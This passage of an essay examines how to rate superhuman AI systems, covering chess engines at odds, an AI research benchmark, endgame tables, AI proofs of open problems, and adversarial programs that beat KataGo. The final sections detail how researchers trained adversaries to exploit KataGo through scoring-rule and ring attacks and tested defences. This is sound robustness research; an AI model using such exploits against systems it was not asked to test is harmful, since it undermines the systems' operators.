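Komodo had been performing in the low 1900s against humans at knight odds. Kaufman added 1,461 points for the knight and got a rating of about 3400. But he had to extrapolate the knight's value, because Komodo judged knight odds to be a handicap of 3.3 pawns and the largest handicap he had tested was 2.3. Laskos pointed out that the larger measured values are also shaky. At a 931-point gap, the weaker side earns about two points in 400 games, and a single extra draw lowers the estimated gap to 890.

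### A knight is worth more to a stronger player

Knight odds are hard to convert into rating points because a knight's value depends on how strong the players are. Two beginners may each lose several pieces in a game, so starting a knight ahead changes the result only somewhat. Between strong engines, an extra knight wins practically every time. *Chess: handicap by Elo*, an online discussion, quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, but only about 600 when the weaker player is rated lower. Kaufman, who was rated about 2400, broke even when he gave knight odds to students rated about 1800.

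Kaufman's students and the players who broke even with Komodo were thus of similar strength, but the two methods value the knight at 600 and 1,461 points. If the knight were worth 600 points, Komodo's rating would be about 2500, which is too low for an engine that was beating grandmasters while giving smaller odds. The two sets of games differed in pace and seriousness, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that an engine some 1,000 points stronger than Kaufman did little better without a knight than he did. Strength in ordinary chess apparently doesn't fully carry over to games at odds.

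Small handicaps are safer than large ones for linking human and engine ratings. In the 2020 discussion with Laskos, Kaufman started from draw odds, where a draw counts as a loss for the stronger side. When two engines are rated above about 3000, one that is nearly 200 points weaker almost never wins a game. If the stronger engine wins half the games and draws the rest, it scores 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points, and draw odds would make the match even. Draw odds are therefore worth about 191 points at that level, regardless of the engines or the time control. Kaufman thought that a missing f-pawn should have a similarly stable value, which testers could measure in games between engines. The same approach valued a knight at 1,100 or 1,200 points, and he doubted whether that was realistic.

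### Engines built to play at odds

Until 2024, the engines that gave odds were the same programs used for ordinary chess. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it starts a knight down, it evaluates every move as losing and plays the one that would hold out longest against another engine, but that move may pose no difficulty for a human.

Leela's developers therefore trained a separate network. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that it learned from knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. The earlier version had scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara in games with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the specialised network scored 8 out of 10 at the same pace against Liang, whose rating was almost identical to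 Navara's. The two scores imply a gain of about 430 rating points in nine months, but this estimate is very rough because there were only 16 games.

The odds version also avoids exchanging pieces, because trailing by eight units to nine is better than trailing by four to five. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) says that the odds version is far better than any normal engine at odds games against programs trained on human games.

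When giving odds, Leela plays worse if it searches for longer. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that a deeper search rates its position as hopeless, so the engine stops trying moves that a person might answer wrongly. After testing against imitation grandmasters, the developers limited it to 20,000 positions a move at knight odds, about one second of search, and to 800 at queen odds. After a poor first day against Benjamin, who had an hour for each game, they raised the knight-odds limit to 30,000, and Leela won the rest of the match by one game. Kaufman did not know why 30,000 worked better against real people, for whom the imitation grandmasters are only a proxy.

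These changes make it hard to measure engine progress from odds matches. Komodo broke even at knight odds with players rated in the low 1900s. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts Leela's break-even rating for the same odds at about 2600, even in slow games. The break-even rating rose by roughly 700 points, while the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 84 points between 2018 and 2023. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to play against people from a lost position. Adding the value of a knight to 2600 would give the rating of the Leela specialized for odds games, not the ordinary Leela.

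### Which human rating?

The result also depends on the clock. Liang lost six games, all at three minutes plus two seconds, and won one and drew three of the four slower games. At the Jerusalem event, people had 90 minutes a game against Leela, which played without a rook. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321 with a margin of error of roughly 120 points. In blitz at the same odds, it performed at 2909 against some of the world's best players. In Jerusalem, it performed better against titled players, at 2417, than against the whole field. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes this to Leela allowing early draws by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

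The same games can give an engine ratings hundreds of points apart, depending on which human rating scale is used. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave a queen for a knight, and Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually did. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) calculates Leela's performance from the opponents' ratings on four scales: 2582 in FIDE blitz, 2614 in FIDE classical, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. None of these figures includes an added value for the handicap.

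Go has a more orderly handicap system than chess. The weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game, and amateur ranks are spaced so that one rank corresponds to roughly one stone. A program that breaks even with top professionals while giving them two stones is two stones stronger, and players know from experience how large that gap is. The handicap increases in small steps that look equal, and the game stays recognisably the same. But a stone decides more games between professionals than between beginners, so its value in rating points, like that of a knight in chess, depends on how strong the players are.

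### A handicap measured in computing time

A chess engine can play at odds by giving up a knight. A tester could similarly handicap an AI research assistant by cutting its time, computing budget or tools until it did no better than a person. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar method to compare AI models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments and interpreting the results.

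The test has eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model under test describes an experiment, and the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt on each as the baseline. They then compare how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score $s$:

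$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's hours to reach } s}{\text{model's hours to reach } s}$$

Here $s$ is the lower of the two final scores, and the side that earned it is counted as taking the full 40 hours. If a model needs 20 hours to match the expert's 40-hour score, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30, which corresponds to matching the expert in about 17 hours. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from 35 hours down to 9.

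This is more like giving an opponent extra time on the clock than giving up a piece. It is a sounder measure than knight odds because an hour on a particular chip will be the same amount of computing next year, and because a program computes the score on hidden test data, so nobody has to judge work better than their own.

But Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the same 40 hours and read the ratio off the progress curves, rather than restricting the model until the contest was even. Opus 5.5's ratio stays between 2.0 and 2.4 if all the runs are cut off afterwards at any point from 10 hours on. A model that knew it had only 17 hours might plan differently, though. The ratio also doesn't imply that an expert with 92 hours would reach Opus 5.5's final score, because no expert had more than 40.

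The value of an hour also changes as the work proceeds, much as a knight's value changes with playing strength. When progress has slowed, a small lead in score can correspond to many hours. Opus 5.5's final results were only 1.14 times as good as the experts' when measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. The choice of unit also affects the trend. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Opus 5.5's advantage looks far larger than 2.3 when measured in money, since a run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

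TasteVal also needs shared opponents. Once a model beats the expert's best score, a direct comparison with the expert shows only how fast the model reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, and older ones with GPT-4 or the experts. To convert between neighbouring references, they use models that can be measured against both. The conversion ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks, so they estimate it separately for each. Old models keep their scores when new ones are added, unlike in a rating pool fitted all at once. But the score of every model beyond the experts depends on conversions that no person can check directly, and the comparison with humans relies on about three people per task.

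The tasks were also unusually tidy. In real research the scoring method is usually hidden, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also not faced the harder version, so 0.54 understates the model's ability relative to theirs. A real odds match would give both sides the same untidy problem and increase the experts' computing budget until their results matched the model's.

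## Perfect play, solved positions and computer-checked proofs

TasteVal's compute multiplier measures how far a model is ahead of an expert, but not how close either comes to the best possible result, which nobody knows. For some other problems, people know the best result or can at least recognise a correct answer with certainty. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every chess position with up to seven pieces, and they can check a mathematical proof step by step. Neither check needs a judge stronger than the system under test, and the correct answers won't change over time.

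### Endgame tables

A program builds an endgame table by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every legal arrangement of, say, king and queen against king and rook, and marks the checkmates as lost for the side to move. A position is won if some move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, which smaller tables already cover. The table is exact regardless of how well the programmer plays chess.

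Ken Thompson, one of the programmers of Belle, used such a table to test the grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978. Regan recounts that the table showed a rook defending against a queen could often leave its king, harass the enemy king from the side and survive for up to 31 moves. Players had always assumed that the rook must stay near its king. Thompson challenged Browne to win with the queen within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed, studied the ending, and captured the rook on move 50 of his second attempt. With the table, people could see how far his play was from perfect without knowing his rating or the computer's.

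The first seven-piece tables, computed on the Lomonosov supercomputer in Moscow, take up 140 terabytes and include a forced win of 545 moves. A Lichess announcement by revoof, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free set. A tester still has to choose whether to apply the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Some wins in a table that ignores this rule are draws in a real game.

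A tester scores a player by counting the moves that worsen the result under perfect play, turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) applied this test to human games that had reached six pieces or fewer. Amateurs made many errors in these simple-looking positions, and even the world's best players made some.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran the same test on Leela Chess Zero in endings with three and four pieces. They counted the errors of an intermediate and a strong version, each with and without search. Without search, the engine plays the move its neural network rates highest, while with search it examines the continuations before choosing. The comparison separates what the network has learned from what search corrects, and both are measured against the same fixed target of zero errors.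 Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the test to five pieces.

Error rates from tables are easy to misread. Suppose an engine makes a mistake in one position in 1,000. If its mistakes are independent, about 3% of endings that last 30 moves will contain at least one. And if nine positions in ten are so easy that every reasonable move keeps the result, the engine is making a mistake in one in 100 of the others. The rate therefore depends on whether the tester samples from the whole table, which includes many arrangements no game would produce, or from positions that players reach.

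Tables can also correct a strong engine's evaluation. Regan gives a seven-piece position in which engines put White one or two pawns ahead, but the tables show a draw. A tester who graded moves by the engine's evaluation would reward White for preserving an advantage that can't win the game.

But chess starts with 32 pieces, and the decisions that separate the best engines mostly come long before the board is nearly empty. An engine that plays flawlessly with four pieces could still choose bad plans with twenty. It could also mishandle a rare ending and still beat every human, because few games reach it. Many engines can look up the tables while they play, so a perfect score may show only that the engine was looking up the answers. And once the error rate is close to zero, the test is saturated, even if engines could still improve a lot in the rest of the game.

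### Games solved from the start

Researchers have solved some whole games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play. They searched forward from the opening until every line they needed reached a position in a table of endings with ten pieces or fewer. Hiroki Takizawa reported in 2023 that Othello is also a draw. A program that follows either solution can't lose from the starting position, so it could sit at the top of a rating pool as an opponent that nobody will ever surpass. A draw against it shows only that the other player made no losing mistake in that game, which may have followed an easy line.

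The gap between beating everybody and playing perfectly is easiest to see in games small enough for a computer to judge every position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines how programs built like AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing itself, play two such games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar, and the one left with the poisoned corner loses. The paper calls play superhuman if it beats people or strong practical programs, and perfect only if it is optimal in every legal position. A program can give away won positions and still have a very high win rate, because its usual opponents don't exploit the mistakes.

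### A ceiling on chess ratings

Nobody has solved chess, but almost everyone who has studied the question thinks the starting position is a draw. If so, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistake. Regan derives a limit on ratings from this. Suppose a player rated $R$ can draw a share $d$ of games against any opponent at all, and loses the rest. That player scores $d/2$, so no opponent can build up a lead of more than the $x$ that the Elo formula gives for this score:

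$$\frac{1}{1+10^{x/400}} = \frac{d}{2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{2-d}{d}$$

| Share of games drawn against anyone | Score | Opponent's largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 1,320 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 920 |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 798 |
| 1 in 5 | 10% | 382 |
| 1 in 2 | 25% | 191 |

Regan considered a player rated 2800, such as Vladimir Kramnik. If Kramnik could draw one game in fifty against any opponent, nobody could get a rating above 3598 (2800 + 798) by playing him. This limit is close to 3571, the rating that Regan's formula based on move quality gives for error-free play.

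The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one in fifty is a guess: no human has played a perfect opponent. If the true share were one in a hundred, the ceiling would rise by about 120 points. The choice of curve matters as much. Elo's original system used a normal distribution, under which a 1% score corresponds to a gap of about 660 points, and the ceiling would be about 3460. The two curves nearly coincide for gaps of 200 points, which many results can be used to check, but they diverge at larger gaps, for which there are hardly any results.

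Starting from a strong engine makes the argument depend less on the extreme end of the curve. In a 2016 forum thread, *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan wrote that the Stockfish or Komodo of the day could probably score at least 10% against any opponent. By the formula, no opponent could then be more than 382 points better. (Regan gives 366, close to the normal curve's figure.) In his seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan calls a player "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent, and thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17 qualifies at slow time limits. If so, no opponent could be more than 191 points above it. He puts the rating of perfect play somewhere between 3500 and 4000.

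These engines would have to vary their moves a little. Otherwise, an opponent who knew exactly how an engine would reply could steer every game to a position it misplays, much as Laskos beat Micro-Max by repeating an earlier win. With that variation, researchers can test part of the assumption, because the 2016 engines still run. If any newer engine took more than 90% of the points from them under the same conditions, Regan's 10% would be too high. Even if none did, a stronger player might do so later.

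A ceiling of $R + 191$ also depends on the rating scale used for $R$. CCRL's blitz rating of 3792 for Stockfish 17.1 gives a ceiling of 3983, while CEGT's rating of 3612 for the newer Stockfish 18 gives 3803.

### Estimates from 3200 to 25,000

Extending the line in Regan's graphs of average error to zero gives a lower figure, between 3200 and 3400 in the forum post and 3193 for games from the second half of 2024. Engines with higher list ratings than that still lose games. Different rating scales might explain this, but it is more likely that the engine Regan uses to judge moves cannot distinguish between players above about 3100. Extending a different line, the share of moves that match the engine's first choice, to full agreement gives more than 5000. Strong engines agree with one another only about three-quarters of the time in such positions, and extending the line only to that level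 gives about 4000.

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, also arrives at 4000, but by a simpler argument. Chess is a draw, so a player who calculates deeply enough can always force one, and beyond that point nobody can gain rating points by being better. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling should be at 4000, which is Friedel's own estimate. A reader replied that an extrapolation of the rising draw rate in engine games had given 3800 in about 2010, and that 3700 might be more accurate. In the 2016 thread, Laskos extrapolated the shrinking gain from each doubling of an engine's thinking time and got 4400 to 4800 on the CCRL's scale. Hyatt objected that all such figures are guesses until somebody has a perfect player to test.

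It is possible to get a limit without extrapolating, by asking how often a player who moves at random would hold a perfect player to a draw. Take a game of 40 moves a side, with 35 legal moves each time, and suppose pessimistically that only one of the 35 keeps the draw. The random player finds all 40 with probability $(1/35)^{40}$, and scores half a point for doing so:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{35}\right)^{40} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{-63}, \qquad x = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-E}{E} \approx 24{,}800$$

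The random mover on Lichess had a rating of 446, so perfect play would be rated no higher than about 25,300. This bound is too loose to be useful, and it rises with the length of the game. With 64 moves a side instead of 40, the maximum gap between the random mover and perfect play grows to about 39,600 points. Replacing the random mover with a player that chooses at random among three sensible moves, one of which always holds the draw, cuts the 40-move gap to about 7,750. That is still nearly ten times the gap in Kramnik's case, and someone has to decide which moves are sensible.

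### A perfect player with a modest rating

These estimates suggest that a perfect player would have an enormous rating, but one that picked at random among drawing moves might not. A complete table of chess would sort moves only into those that keep the result of perfect play and those that worsen it. If the starting position is a draw, most of White's 20 possible first moves probably keep the draw, including several that no master would play. The random player would never lose, but it would keep drifting into slightly unpleasant positions where only a few moves held the draw, and it would rarely set its opponent a difficult problem.

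If this player drew every game against engines rated 3600, its performance rating would be 3600. Suppose it then played club players rated 2000, won the 40% of games in which they blundered badly, and drew the rest. It would score 70%, which corresponds to a rating 147 points above theirs, or 2147. The percentages are invented, but the example shows how a player could earn ratings about 1,450 points apart without making a mistake in either event.

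A better version could let Stockfish choose among the drawing moves, which would be just as safe and win more often. Against a known opponent, a player might do better still by making a move that loses in theory but that this opponent won't refute, though the player would then no longer be perfect by the table's standard. So perfect play has no single rating. This objection doesn't apply to Regan's ceiling, because the ceiling covers every possible player, including whichever one would score best against the reference engine. But a perfect record against an endgame table doesn't imply that a player is good at beating opponents.

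### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can give the same certainty as an endgame table, for problems that no table could cover. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, or on whether anyone understands it. The checker can be far less capable than whoever wrote the proof, just as a weak chess player can confirm a checkmate delivered by a much stronger one.

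The website Left to Solve invites people to set AI agents to work on open problems and uses a proof checker to verify the results. It lists 57,410 problems, of which 1,939, or about 3%, had been stated in Lean. Translating the rest requires human judgement, because the checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. A small translation error can make a deep question trivial. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, found some of them ambiguous even in ordinary language and had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

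Open problems can test a system too capable for any exam, because no examiner needs to know the answer beforehand. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

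The new rate is at least 70 times the earlier average, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more able the systems are than mathematicians. People had already solved the famous problems within their reach, so the remaining ones were all too hard for them, though many may have been only slightly too hard. If so, a modest advance beyond the best humans could solve many of them at once, as could a huge one. More money and computing time would also raise the rate without any change in ability.

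One proposal is to rate mathematical results by how rare they are among people. About 4.1 million people are born in the United States each year, and an American gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils, about once every two years. Perfect scorers are therefore roughly one in 8 million. IQ scores are defined to follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this rarity corresponds to an IQ of 177. AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026.

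The conversion assumes that everybody with the ability enters the contest, and that the bell curve holds at an extreme where nobody can check it. It cannot be used for open problems, because no human has solved them and there is no count of solvers to convert. Even one person among all 8 billion alive would correspond to an IQ of only about 195, and the conversion could not distinguish between systems past that point.

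### What a solved problem measures

Once somebody publishes a proof, later models can learn it in training, so evaluators can no longer use the problem to test whether those models would have found the proof themselves. Chess engines, by contrast, can play the same opponent for decades. Two laboratories could run their models on the same problem before either published, and models trained before the proof appeared can still be tested on it, but each new generation of models needs new problems.

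No one knows beforehand how difficult those problems are. How long a problem has stood open depends partly on how many people tried it. Between January 2024 and August 2025, Bloom's site changed the status of 111 Erdős problems from open to solved, and some of the solutions had been in print for years without anyone connecting them to the problems. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tries to reduce choice over which problems to count by using lists that mathematicians compiled in advance, such as David Hilbert's and Ben Green's, but still calls the solving rate a crude metric.

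ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance. Language models compare the problems in pairs, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a ranking, much as a rating program does with game results. According to the site, the ranking doesn't forecast which problems will be solved next. A tester could use it to weight each success, but the weights would then come from AI judges, even if a proof checker had confirmed every proof.

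Successes are also hard to interpret without a count of the failures. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which, it said, the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that people wrote up the arguments with help from the model that had found them, and that the model then formalised them. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean per problem. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The model's success rate would be 100% if OpenAI tried ten problems and 1% if it tried 1,000, and the ten proofs would be equally correct in either case. Left to Solve keeps a public "graveyard" of failed attempts with reasons,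 which would let a tester calculate such a rate for problems on that site.

A more basic objection came from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Tao (2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy worked for generations because solving a famous problem usually took a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying, teaching and connecting to the rest of the subject. AI systems can now produce the proof without the rest of this process, and the medallists think that companies are harming mathematics by using problems as a benchmark.

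Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three and revised 14 more within a day. A proof checker can keep up with that volume if the proofs are in a formal language, but the people who would have to find the ideas in the papers cannot.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the idea of mathematical understanding has changed before. Humans proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. They may well do so, but it would take years, and people would still be judging what a proof is worth.

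The medallists' objection doesn't make the results less real as measurements. Finding a proof that nobody could find is an ability, and a checked proof is about as good as evidence of it gets. But it isn't evidence of everything a mathematician would once have needed to find that proof. djbinder's figures count against the suspicion that AI mostly settles conjectures by searching for a single counterexample. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The other four-fifths of the AI results could still include long, correct proofs that teach nobody anything, and a proof checker would accept those too.

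## Go programs with superhuman ratings that lose to weak opponents

A Go program's rating depends only on the games it has played, whereas a proof checker examines every step of a proof. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has a rating far above any human's. In 2022 researchers trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though beginners could beat that program. KataGo's rating came largely from games between versions of the same program, as did most of DeepMind's evidence about its AlphaGo programs a few years earlier.

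### How DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. That October, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself.

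In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated these programs using results from an internal tournament played at five seconds a move. They calculated the ratings with BayesElo, which the CCRL also uses for chess engines.

| Program | Rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat professionals 60–0 online |
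| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 | – |

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" anchored its rating scale by fixing AlphaGo Fan and three older programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo, at their ratings from earlier work. It also included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because otherwise AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

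Those two matches had ten games, and the humans won one. Taken alone, the 4–1 score puts AlphaGo Lee 241 Elo points above Lee Sedol. If Lee Sedol had won one more game, the gap would have been 70 points, and if he had won none, the score would have set no upper limit on the gap.

The 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master is also uncertain. No other program in the tournament was rated between them, and with a gap that large the weaker program should win about one game in 630. Unless the two played thousands of games, the estimate probably depends mostly on BayesElo's prior. A smaller AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but that only shows that its lead was probably more than about 600 points. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master is more reliable. The ratings predict a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero scored 89% in a separate match with two hours for each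 player.

The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) treated a Go program's rating of 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human's, as a measurement. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1,500 points lower will win about one game in 5,600. No results against human players came close to testing this prediction.

### Why self-play ratings run high

A program that trains against itself learns whatever beats its current version. Some of what it learns is better Go, and some only exploits mistakes that other players don't make. Ratings based on games between the new version and the old one include both kinds of gain in full, so they overstate how much the program has improved against other players, and this error accumulates with each new version.

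The Swedish chess list already exaggerated rating differences between similar programs, and self-play training can make this worse because each version learns to exploit its predecessor's mistakes. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, every version could beat the one before it without any overall progress. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) cites this artificial inflation as one reason to distrust Elo ratings in machine learning.

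Wang, Gleave and colleagues faced a related problem in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) when they tried to place a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero on the human rating scale. The copy had never played a person, but it had played programs whose human ranks were roughly known. The best human was rated 3,845 at the time.

| Program used as the anchor | AlphaZero's lead over it | AlphaZero's resulting human rating |
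|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 2,099 | 3,174, among the top 300 |
| Pachi, 10,000 simulated games per move | 1,868 | 3,813, close to the best human |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulated games per move | 1,230 | 3,419, among the top 100 |

The same program's rating varies by 639 points depending on the anchor. The two Pachi rows also allow a rough comparison of gains against programs and against people. With ten times as many simulations, Pachi gained 638 points in games between programs. Wang and colleagues put the weaker setting at 2-dan among human players and the stronger at no more than 4-dan. By the European Go Federation's formula, those two ranks are about 244 Elo points apart, so the games between programs overstated the gain against people by a factor of at least 2.6.

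Lower on the scale, games between programs understate the gap in strength. They put the weaker Pachi only 231 points above GnuGo, but the programs' human ranks imply a gap of about 870. All these ranks are approximate, and Pachi is an older kind of program that did not learn by self-play, so 2.6 is not an estimate of AlphaGo Zero's inflation. But the figures suggest that dividing every gap by one number would not correct the scale.

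A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018) made the same point about Go programs in general, and added that they behave differently from humans in handicap games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Shin had five hours a game, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. The result confirms that KataGo is stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, but it is hard to convert into rating points.

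### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo, when it searches 512 positions per move, would rate about 4,500 on the scale used for human players, more than 600 points above the best human. They then trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary's neural network began with random weights and played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so training did not push it to imitate KataGo's style. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies when choosing a move, but it had no access to the network's internals. Its first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or let KataGo search more positions.

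Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass when KataGo seemed far ahead, which ended the game while the adversary had more points under the computer rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected KataGo, found a weakness in the play itself. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that even a fairly new player might find, but it typically puts its own winning chances above 99% until just before the capture.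 (The researchers call this a cyclic attack. "Ring attack" is clearer here, because cycles among players come up below.)

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone. When the stones form a ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network may count the same points several times.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
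|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

A search of 10 million positions takes more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also had KataGo search a billion positions from each of five decisive positions in games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on the public Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. But a tester using only its games against KataGo would have rated it 623 Elo points above KataGo. Added to KataGo's estimated 4,500, that gives a rating above 5,100, about the same as AlphaGo Zero's.

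People can use the ring attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

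Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing like an idiot (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke thought he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick. That is plausible, since the attack works on several similarly built programs, but nobody has tested it on the 2017 AlphaGo.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

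From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against a KataGo that searched 1,600 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and its win rate rose to 47% even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

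Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether KataGo's network design made it vulnerable.

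The table shows how new adversaries performed against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
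| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then can't capture one in return because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position, a rule included in KataGo's training.

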